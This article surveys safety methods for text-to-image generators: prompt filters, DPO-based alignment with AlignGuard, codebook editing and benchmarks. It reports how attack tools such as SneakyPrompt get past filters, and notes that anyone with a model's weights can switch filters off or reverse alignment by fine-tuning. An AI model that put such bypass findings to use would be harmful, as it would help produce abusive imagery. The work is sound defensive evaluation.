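*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drew on over 35,000 prompts to test Latent Guard, taken from COCO captions, several collections of openly harmful prompts and the output of five attack tools. Latent Guard caught 50% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked 14% of the safe ones, with an accuracy of 0.763 and an AUC of 0.758. About 70% of the prompts were harmless, so a filter that blocked nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.7.

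In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) found that Latent Guard blocked 16% of harmless COCO captions, a similar false-alarm rate, and caught 35% of the prompts in their version of I2P. Wang and colleagues had split I2P by severity, and Latent Guard caught 25% of the milder prompts and 36% of the harsher ones.

On an equal mix of I2P prompts and COCO captions, those rates would give an accuracy of roughly 0.6. Yang and colleagues tested such a mix and measured 0.57. The original paper's 0.701 is well above these, and the tuned threshold is one likely reason. It can't be the only one, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and theirs was also lower, at 0.669 compared with the original 0.749. By their figures, catching 95% of the unsafe prompts would mean blocking 86% of the safe ones.

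Latent Guard's results vary greatly with the kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that it caught 97% of prompts from 4chan, which are mostly openly hateful, but only 36% of a set of 200 sexual and bloody prompts. Maljkovic and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.88 on one collection of explicit prompts, but 0.63 and 0.57 on two others. On all three, missed unsafe prompts were a bigger problem than false alarms.

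The teams also disagree with Liu and colleagues about altered prompts. In the original supplement, which used SneakyPrompt and two other extra tools, Latent Guard's accuracy was 0.806. Wang and colleagues found that Latent Guard caught only 24% of SneakyPrompt's output. When Maljkovic and colleagues applied SneakyPrompt to a different set of prompts, Latent Guard caught 18%. Liu and colleagues had altered only the listed concept in each CoPro prompt, so their test was much closer to the layer's training data.

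In these comparisons, all three teams trained their detectors on material from the same sources as some of the tests. Wang and colleagues, for example, took 2,000 training prompts at random from the pool that supplied the test prompts, and Yang and colleagues trained on I2P and COCO. Their detectors' accuracies of 99% and 92% are therefore not a fair measure of how far Latent Guard lags behind. The choice of concept list could also explain part of Latent Guard's poor results, given how much a shorter list hurt its performance on *Unsafe Diffusion*.

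GuardT2I is a fairer comparison because, like Latent Guard, it was not developed by the researchers running these tests. It uses a language model to turn the text encoder's output back into ordinary text, which can reveal what an obscure prompt means. Its AUC was 0.916 against Latent Guard's 0.758 in Wang and colleagues' test, and 0.872 against 0.669 in Yang and colleagues' test on plain I2P prompts. Maljkovic and colleagues' results were more mixed, and Latent Guard did better on two of their three collections of paired safe and unsafe prompts.

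Latent Guard took 168 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 352 for GuardT2I. The original Latent Guard paper reported only 1 millisecond, perhaps partly because that figure leaves out the text encoder.

### Later filters that use the generator's embeddings

Several newer filters also work on the text encoder's output, but they return to classifying prompts instead of matching them with a list. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined the embedding of the marker that ends each prompt, which gathers information from all the words before it. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, prompts with injected nonsense text lay farther from harmless prompts than unsafe prompts that only used different wording. This fits the earlier result that a language model detected garbled prompts more easily than plain ones.

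SafeGuider passes this one embedding to a small neural network trained on safe and unsafe examples. If the network classifies a prompt as unsafe, SafeGuider searches for words to drop until the embedding scores as safe but still resembles the original. The user then gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal. Attacks succeeded at most 5.48% of the time, including attacks of kinds absent from training. Qi and colleagues compared SafeGuider with ten other safeguards, including GuardT2I and ESD, but not with Latent Guard.

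Wang and colleagues argue that the encoder's final output is poorly suited to detecting unsafe prompts because it mixes signs of harm with everything else in the prompt. Their detector, AEIOU, examines the attention heads inside the encoder. For each head, it finds the direction that best separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, then averages a new prompt's scores along all these directions. It reached 96% accuracy with only ten training prompts. A developer could add a category with a few example prompts, whereas Latent Guard needs only a word or phrase.

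*InGuard*, from September 2026, tests a classifier of this kind on five current open-weight generators. The classifier averages the text encoder's token embeddings and passes the result to a small network, which grades pornography and gore from 0 to 5 and identifies controlled cartoon characters. The researchers tested it on 10,000 prompts, most of them written by a vision-language model from real images. They compared it with two classifiers that use separate text encoders, mE5 and mBERT.

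| Prompt classifier | Pornography | Gore | Characters | False alarms | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InGuard, range over five generators | 93.0–93.8% | 95.2–95.8% | 98.2–98.8% | 3.8–6.6% | 6–16 million |
| mE5 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% | 282 million |
| mBERT | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% | 182 million |

The first three columns give accuracy at assigning the right grade or character, which is harder than deciding between safe and unsafe. InGuard beats mE5 by only one to three points, but it adds far fewer parameters because it reuses the generator's encoder. The training and test prompts came from the same process, though from different source images, so accuracy could be lower on other people's prompts. The comparison doesn't include Latent Guard.

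InGuard's classifier has no editable list of concepts, so it needs retraining for each new one. It covers five controlled characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants, and adding a sixth would require new labelled prompts. The researchers leave hate and privacy to future work. Each generator also needs its own trained classifier. A later stage of InGuard uses a list of 34 concepts to steer risky prompts towards safe pictures, but it acts only on prompts that the classifier has flagged.

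*InGuard* also reports that, on the five current generators, an automatic annotator flagged pictures from only 3% to 16% of the pornographic prompts in the older I2P set, compared with 31% to 77% for InGuard's own set. If a filter misses an I2P prompt, it may therefore matter less on these models than on Stable Diffusion, and a good score on I2P is weaker evidence that a filter would protect them.

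## From screening prompts to changing the generator, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off a filter such as Latent Guard. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues next developed AlignGuard, which changes the generator so that it produces safe images even from unsafe prompts. They wanted it to cover all 723 concepts in CoPro, far more than concept erasure could handle. They posted the paper in December 2024 under the name SafetyDPO, and it appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025.

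### Training on pairs of images

AlignGuard learns from pairs of similar images, one unsafe and one safe. CoPro's prompts were a poor source of unsafe images, with an inappropriate probability (IP) of only 0.23, so the researchers kept its concepts but had a different language model, Mistral-Nemo, write new prompts. They told it to make every prompt offensive and to choose the offensive meaning of any ambiguous word. For "gun", one of their good examples describes a gun near a puddle of blood, and one of their bad examples describes children playing with toy guns.

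The new dataset, CoProV2, has an IP of 0.43, close to the figures for prompts that people wrote. It contains 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. As in CoPro, the language model rewrote each unsafe prompt as a safe one. The generator that the researchers wanted to change then drew a picture from each prompt, so nobody had to collect or label images. The researchers assumed that the picture from the safe prompt was the better one. Since the classifiers flagged fewer than half of the pictures from unsafe prompts, many pairs probably contain two harmless pictures.

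### Two uses of one loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs so that it favours the preferred one. For a diffusion model, this means getting better at removing noise from the preferred image than from the rejected one. Let $\ell(x, p)$ be the model's error when it estimates the noise added to image $x$, given prompt $p$, and let $\ell_{ref}$ be the same error for a frozen copy of the original model. With $x^+$ as the preferred image and $x^-$ as the rejected one, the loss is

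$$L_{DPO}(x^+, x^-, p) = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[(\ell(x^+,p) - \ell_{ref}(x^+,p)) - (\ell(x^-,p) - \ell_{ref}(x^-,p))]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 5,000, controls how much small differences in error matter. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the term in square brackets is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.0002 and raises it on the rejected image by the same amount. The term in brackets is then −0.0004, multiplying it by −5,000 gives 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

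AlignGuard applies this loss twice to each pair, with the safe image preferred both times. The first loss uses the unsafe prompt, which trains the generator to produce the safe image anyway. The second uses the safe prompt, so that the generator keeps following harmless prompts. Removing the second loss worsened all three metrics, raising IP on CoProV2 from 0.07 to 0.16 and FID from 70.96 to 74.82, and lowering CLIPScore from 32.32 to 30.78.

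Developers usually train language models to refuse unsafe requests, so the researchers also tried training the generator to produce a visual refusal. With a black image as the preferred output, IP was 0.21 and FID worsened to 85.38. Using the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it gave an IP of 0.16 and slightly better image quality than training on the paired safe images. The paired images worked best for safety, perhaps because they show the generator which parts of a scene to change and which to keep.

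### Merging seven LoRAs into one

Training on every kind of harm at once was less effective. Liu and colleagues suspect that context makes this difficult, since a kitchen with knives is harmless but a person threatening someone with a knife is not. They expected the generator to learn such distinctions more easily within one category, so they trained a separate LoRA (a small set of added weights that adjusts a large model) for each of the seven I2P categories. On a single graphics card, each LoRA took about two hours to train for Stable Diffusion and 18 hours for the larger SDXL.

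Loading all seven LoRAs together can make them interfere with one another, and running them separately multiplies the computation. The researchers' solution, Co-Merge, builds a single LoRA from parts of the seven. It runs 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly across the categories, through the generator with each LoRA in turn. For each neuron, it counts how often each LoRA's version responds most strongly, and puts the version with the highest count into the merged LoRA.

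Invented counts for one neuron show how this works:

| LoRA | Prompts on which its version responds most strongly |
|---|---|
| Violence | 41 |
| Sexual | 22 |
| Hate | 15 |
| Shocking | 9 |
| Self-harm | 7 |
| Harassment | 4 |
| Illegal activity | 2 |

Co-Merge would copy this neuron from the LoRA for violence and discard the other six versions. It might take the next neuron from the LoRA for sexual content.

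The LoRA merged with Co-Merge had an average IP of 0.07 on CoProV2, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for the individual LoRAs. A single LoRA trained on all the categories scored between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on the category. Averaging the seven LoRAs' weights gave 0.14, with slightly better image quality than Co-Merge. Of the other merging methods, TIES came closest to Co-Merge's IP, at 0.09, but raised FID to 79.79.

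Co-Merge assumes that different kinds of harm involve different neurons. The effects of the individual LoRAs overlapped more than this suggests. The hate LoRA reduced IP on sexual prompts to 0.11, while the LoRA for sexual content reduced it only to 0.16. Merging clearly helped, but the results don't establish that it helped because different harms involve different neurons.

A developer can add the merged LoRA to the model's weights and release only the result, so users have no separate filter to delete. The resulting model runs as fast as the original. Liu and colleagues expect that reversing the change would require retraining, but they did not test how much. Friedrich and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of filtered training data, which suggests that a little retraining may be enough here too. AlignGuard also can't protect a model whose original weights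 are already public, because users can keep running the original. For models that a company hosts itself, the researchers recommend combining AlignGuard with a filter such as Latent Guard.

### AlignGuard against its rivals

The main comparison used SLD at its medium setting, UCE, and ESD-u (a version of ESD meant for removing broad concepts). Lower IP and FID and higher CLIPScore are better. The last two columns come from 3,000 harmless COCO captions.

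| Generator and method | IP, CoProV2 | IP, I2P | IP, Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| with SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| with ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| with UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| with AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 68.90 | 35.60 |
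| with AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 75.20 | 34.67 |

AlignGuard has the lowest IP on all three prompt sets. Its lead is largest on CoProV2, which also supplied its training prompts. On I2P, AlignGuard scores 0.11 and the next best method, SLD, scores 0.19, though SLD's developers had measured 0.09 in their own tests at its maximum setting. On 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that were not in CoProV2, AlignGuard reduced IP from 0.41 to 0.06.

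The researchers gave the competing methods only the names of the seven categories, such as "hate" and "violence", while AlignGuard trained on thousands of prompts and images. They used this short list because two of the methods failed when set to remove all 723 concepts. UCE's IP fell to 0.02, but its CLIPScore fell to 3.06 and its FID rose to 245.36, so its pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompts. ESD-u's IP fell to 0.10, with a CLIPScore of 19.01. SLD still worked with the full list, but its IP hardly changed, at 0.28 on CoProV2.

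These results support the claim that AlignGuard can cover many more concepts than ESD-u or UCE. They are weaker evidence about which method is best at removing a few concepts, since a category name is a crude description of what to remove.

Liu and colleagues also asked 23 volunteers to rate pictures generated from 70 prompts, half of them harmless. The volunteers rated AlignGuard above competing methods both for safety and for how closely the pictures matched the prompt. On harmless prompts, they slightly preferred it to the original model. The researchers attribute this preference to the attractive look of the safe training images.

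The claim that more training data helps has weaker support. IP was 0.10 with a tenth of the data, 0.16 with a quarter, 0.17 with half and 0.07 with all of it. CLIPScore stayed near 27 for the three smaller sets and reached 32.32 with the full one. More data seems to have helped the pictures match their prompts, but its effect on safety is unclear.

Safety also appears to trade off against quality. On SDXL, AlignGuard raised FID from 68.90 to 75.20, a much larger increase than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Making the LoRAs four times as large reduced IP from 0.07 to 0.03 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but raised FID from 70.96 to 77.67.

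### What safety training costs harmless prompts

FID and CLIPScore can miss mistakes that a user would notice at once, such as two vases instead of three. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measures such mistakes with TIFA, a test that breaks each prompt into questions about objects, colours, numbers and positions. A vision-language model answers the questions based on the generated image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions.

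Their clearest example is DES, a method that retrains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It lowered the model's TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6 overall, and from 84.1 to 71.1 on questions about food. The usual measures showed little harm, with FID improving from 17.23 to 16.23 and CLIPScore falling only from 26.5 to 25.5.

Yousaf and colleagues link these losses to changes in the prompt embeddings. Safety training pushed the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together and changed which prompts were neighbours. The categories with the biggest changes tended to lose the most. This explanation doesn't cover AlignGuard, which changes the part of the model that removes noise and leaves the text encoder alone.

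AlignGuard still made Stable Diffusion 2.1 follow prompts less faithfully, lowering its TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9. The drop was largest for questions about activities, from 72.3 to 66.9, while counting improved slightly. The original paper had reported only a small drop in the same model's CLIPScore, from 34.99 to 34.13. The TIFA drop is modest compared with those of several other methods, some of which lost more than ten points on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

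The same researchers found AlignGuard less safe than its developers had. Sexual prompts, most of them produced by attack tools, succeeded against AlignGuard 36.5% of the time on average, and against the researchers' own method, SAGE, 12.2% of the time. The comparison favours SAGE, because the researchers trained it specifically against sexual content and tested only for nudity. But Liu and colleagues had reported an IP of no more than 0.12 for AlignGuard under the same four attack tools, using prompts derived from CoProV2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. AlignGuard's resistance to attack therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompts.

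Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, proved a limit on how much safer a generator can become while staying close to the original. For any prompt $p$,

$$u_{new}(p) \ge u_{orig}(p) - \mathrm{TV}(p)$$

Here $u$ is the average unsafety of the pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. $\mathrm{TV}(p)$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two generators assign to the same set of pictures. If a prompt used to produce an unsafe picture half the time and now does so one time in ten, its distance must be at least 0.4.

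The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't require the model's output for harmless prompts to change. That output changes anyway, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Lee and colleagues measured a larger loss of image quality on COCO captions than the AlignGuard paper did, with FID rising from 32.34 to 38.82 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 32.36 to 39.98 on SDXL. Their IP figures for AlignGuard are identical to that paper's, so they are probably not an independent check of its safety.

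Their own method leaves the generator unchanged and rewrites only risky prompts, then checks the finished picture. It left 97.7% of the COCO captions unchanged, kept FID at 32.46 and had an IP of 0.06 or less on all three unsafe prompt sets. However, anyone with the model's weights can skip the rewriting, which is the weakness that led to AlignGuard. Filters also block some harmless prompts. In the same test, Latent Guard refused 13.5% of the captions.

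### Removing harmful directions from a codebook

Some newer generators build an image token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of using diffusion. Each token stands for a small patch of the image, and a table called the codebook stores a vector for each possible token. The model predicts a token, looks up its vector, and uses that vector to predict the next token. When the sequence is complete, the model decodes it into an image. Many of these models can also interpret images.

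*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026), a June paper from Wuhan University and the Torr Vision Group, presents a way to make such generators safer by editing the codebook. The model first generates pictures and judges for itself which are harmful. It then rewrites the prompts behind the harmful ones, changing as little as possible, and generates safe counterparts. For each pair, the program collects the codebook vectors used for the harmful picture, $F_i^u$, and for the safe one, $F_i^s$, and averages the differences over all $n$ pairs:

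$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i^u - F_i^s)$$

Differences unrelated to harm should largely cancel out in the average. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions that account for most of $E$. With the top $k$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V_k$, the program removes them from the codebook $W$:

$$W_{proj} = W(I - V_k V_k^T)$$

If a codebook entry is the vector (3, 4) and the harmful direction is the first axis, removing that direction leaves (0, 4). The researchers removed eight directions because removing more made the pictures safer but lowered their quality.

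This step also removes some useful information. On harmless captions, CLIPScore fell from 30.48 to 26.11. The program therefore trains a correction $\Delta$ on safe pictures, and a second matrix, $Q$, restricts the correction to directions that play almost no part in $E$:

$$W_{safe} = W_{proj} + \Delta Q$$

In the example, training could change the 4 but could not bring back the 3. The repair raised CLIPScore to 30.19 and the TIFA score from 75.2 to 78.9, close to the original 79.3.

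Janus-Pro 1B was one of the six models tested. The next table gives the share of its pictures from I2P prompts that were flagged, by NudeNet for sexual content and by Q16 for the other categories.

| Category | Original codebook | Safe codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Violence | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Hate | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Illegal activity | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Harassment | 0.31 | 0.15 |
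| Shocking | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The rate fell in every category, by two-thirds for sexual content but by only about a third for illegal activity. Nearly a third of the pictures from the "shocking" prompts were still flagged.

The researchers repeated the process with 100 more pairs each time. The rate for shocking pictures fell from 0.53 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.32 over three rounds, then stayed at about 0.33. The other three categories they tested also levelled off after the third round. Using the same 300 pairs in one round gave 0.34, so most of the gain came from having more pairs rather than from repetition.

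They also compared the safe codebook with a method that changes the model's other weights. That method left more sexual content and raised FID from 68.83 to 92.13, while the safe codebook raised it to 70.66. But they had adapted the other method from one designed to reduce hallucinations, so the result is weak evidence about purpose-built methods such as AlignGuard.

The method avoids human labelling by relying on the model's judgements, which matched people's on 78% to 91% of test pictures, depending on the category. Harm that the model fails to recognise won't enter the pairs, so it may remain in the codebook. Human labels made little difference for pornography but reduced the rate for fraud from 0.17 to 0.14.

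### Harm that comes from a picture's use

All these methods check prompts or pictures for harmful content, but some pictures are harmful without showing anything offensive. The codebook researchers list one such case as future work, in which a model produces a harmless text and a harmless image that are misleading together. The group also published red-teaming papers in 2024 and 2026 on finding weaknesses in image generators.

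In October, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a broader form of this problem in *FVH-Bench*. They call it functional visual harm, which is harm that comes from what a picture helps someone do. Examples include a forged document, a fake login page and a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines. Their test has 669 requests for such pictures, covering areas such as fraud, health and violence.

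The 11 generators tested, including GPT Image 2 and several of Google's Nano Banana models, refused an average of 2.45% of the requests, and none refused more than 5.38%. Three AI models rated how fully each picture fulfilled the harmful purpose of the request on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. People's ratings of 300 pictures agreed closely with the automatic ones. The generators that followed instructions best also tended to produce the most harmful pictures, since a forged record is more useful when its text is legible and its layout looks right.

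Dedicated safety detectors did little better. Zhu and colleagues tested five on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful, and each caught between 1.6% and 44%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% when given a broad safety policy and 90.8% when told to check separately for relevant content, real potential for harm and visual features that support the harmful use. It flagged none of 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds.

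The researchers chose the requests to cover many kinds of harm, so the results don't show how often people make such requests. The ratings measure how useful a picture looks for a harmful purpose, and nobody tested whether the pictures would deceive or injure anyone.
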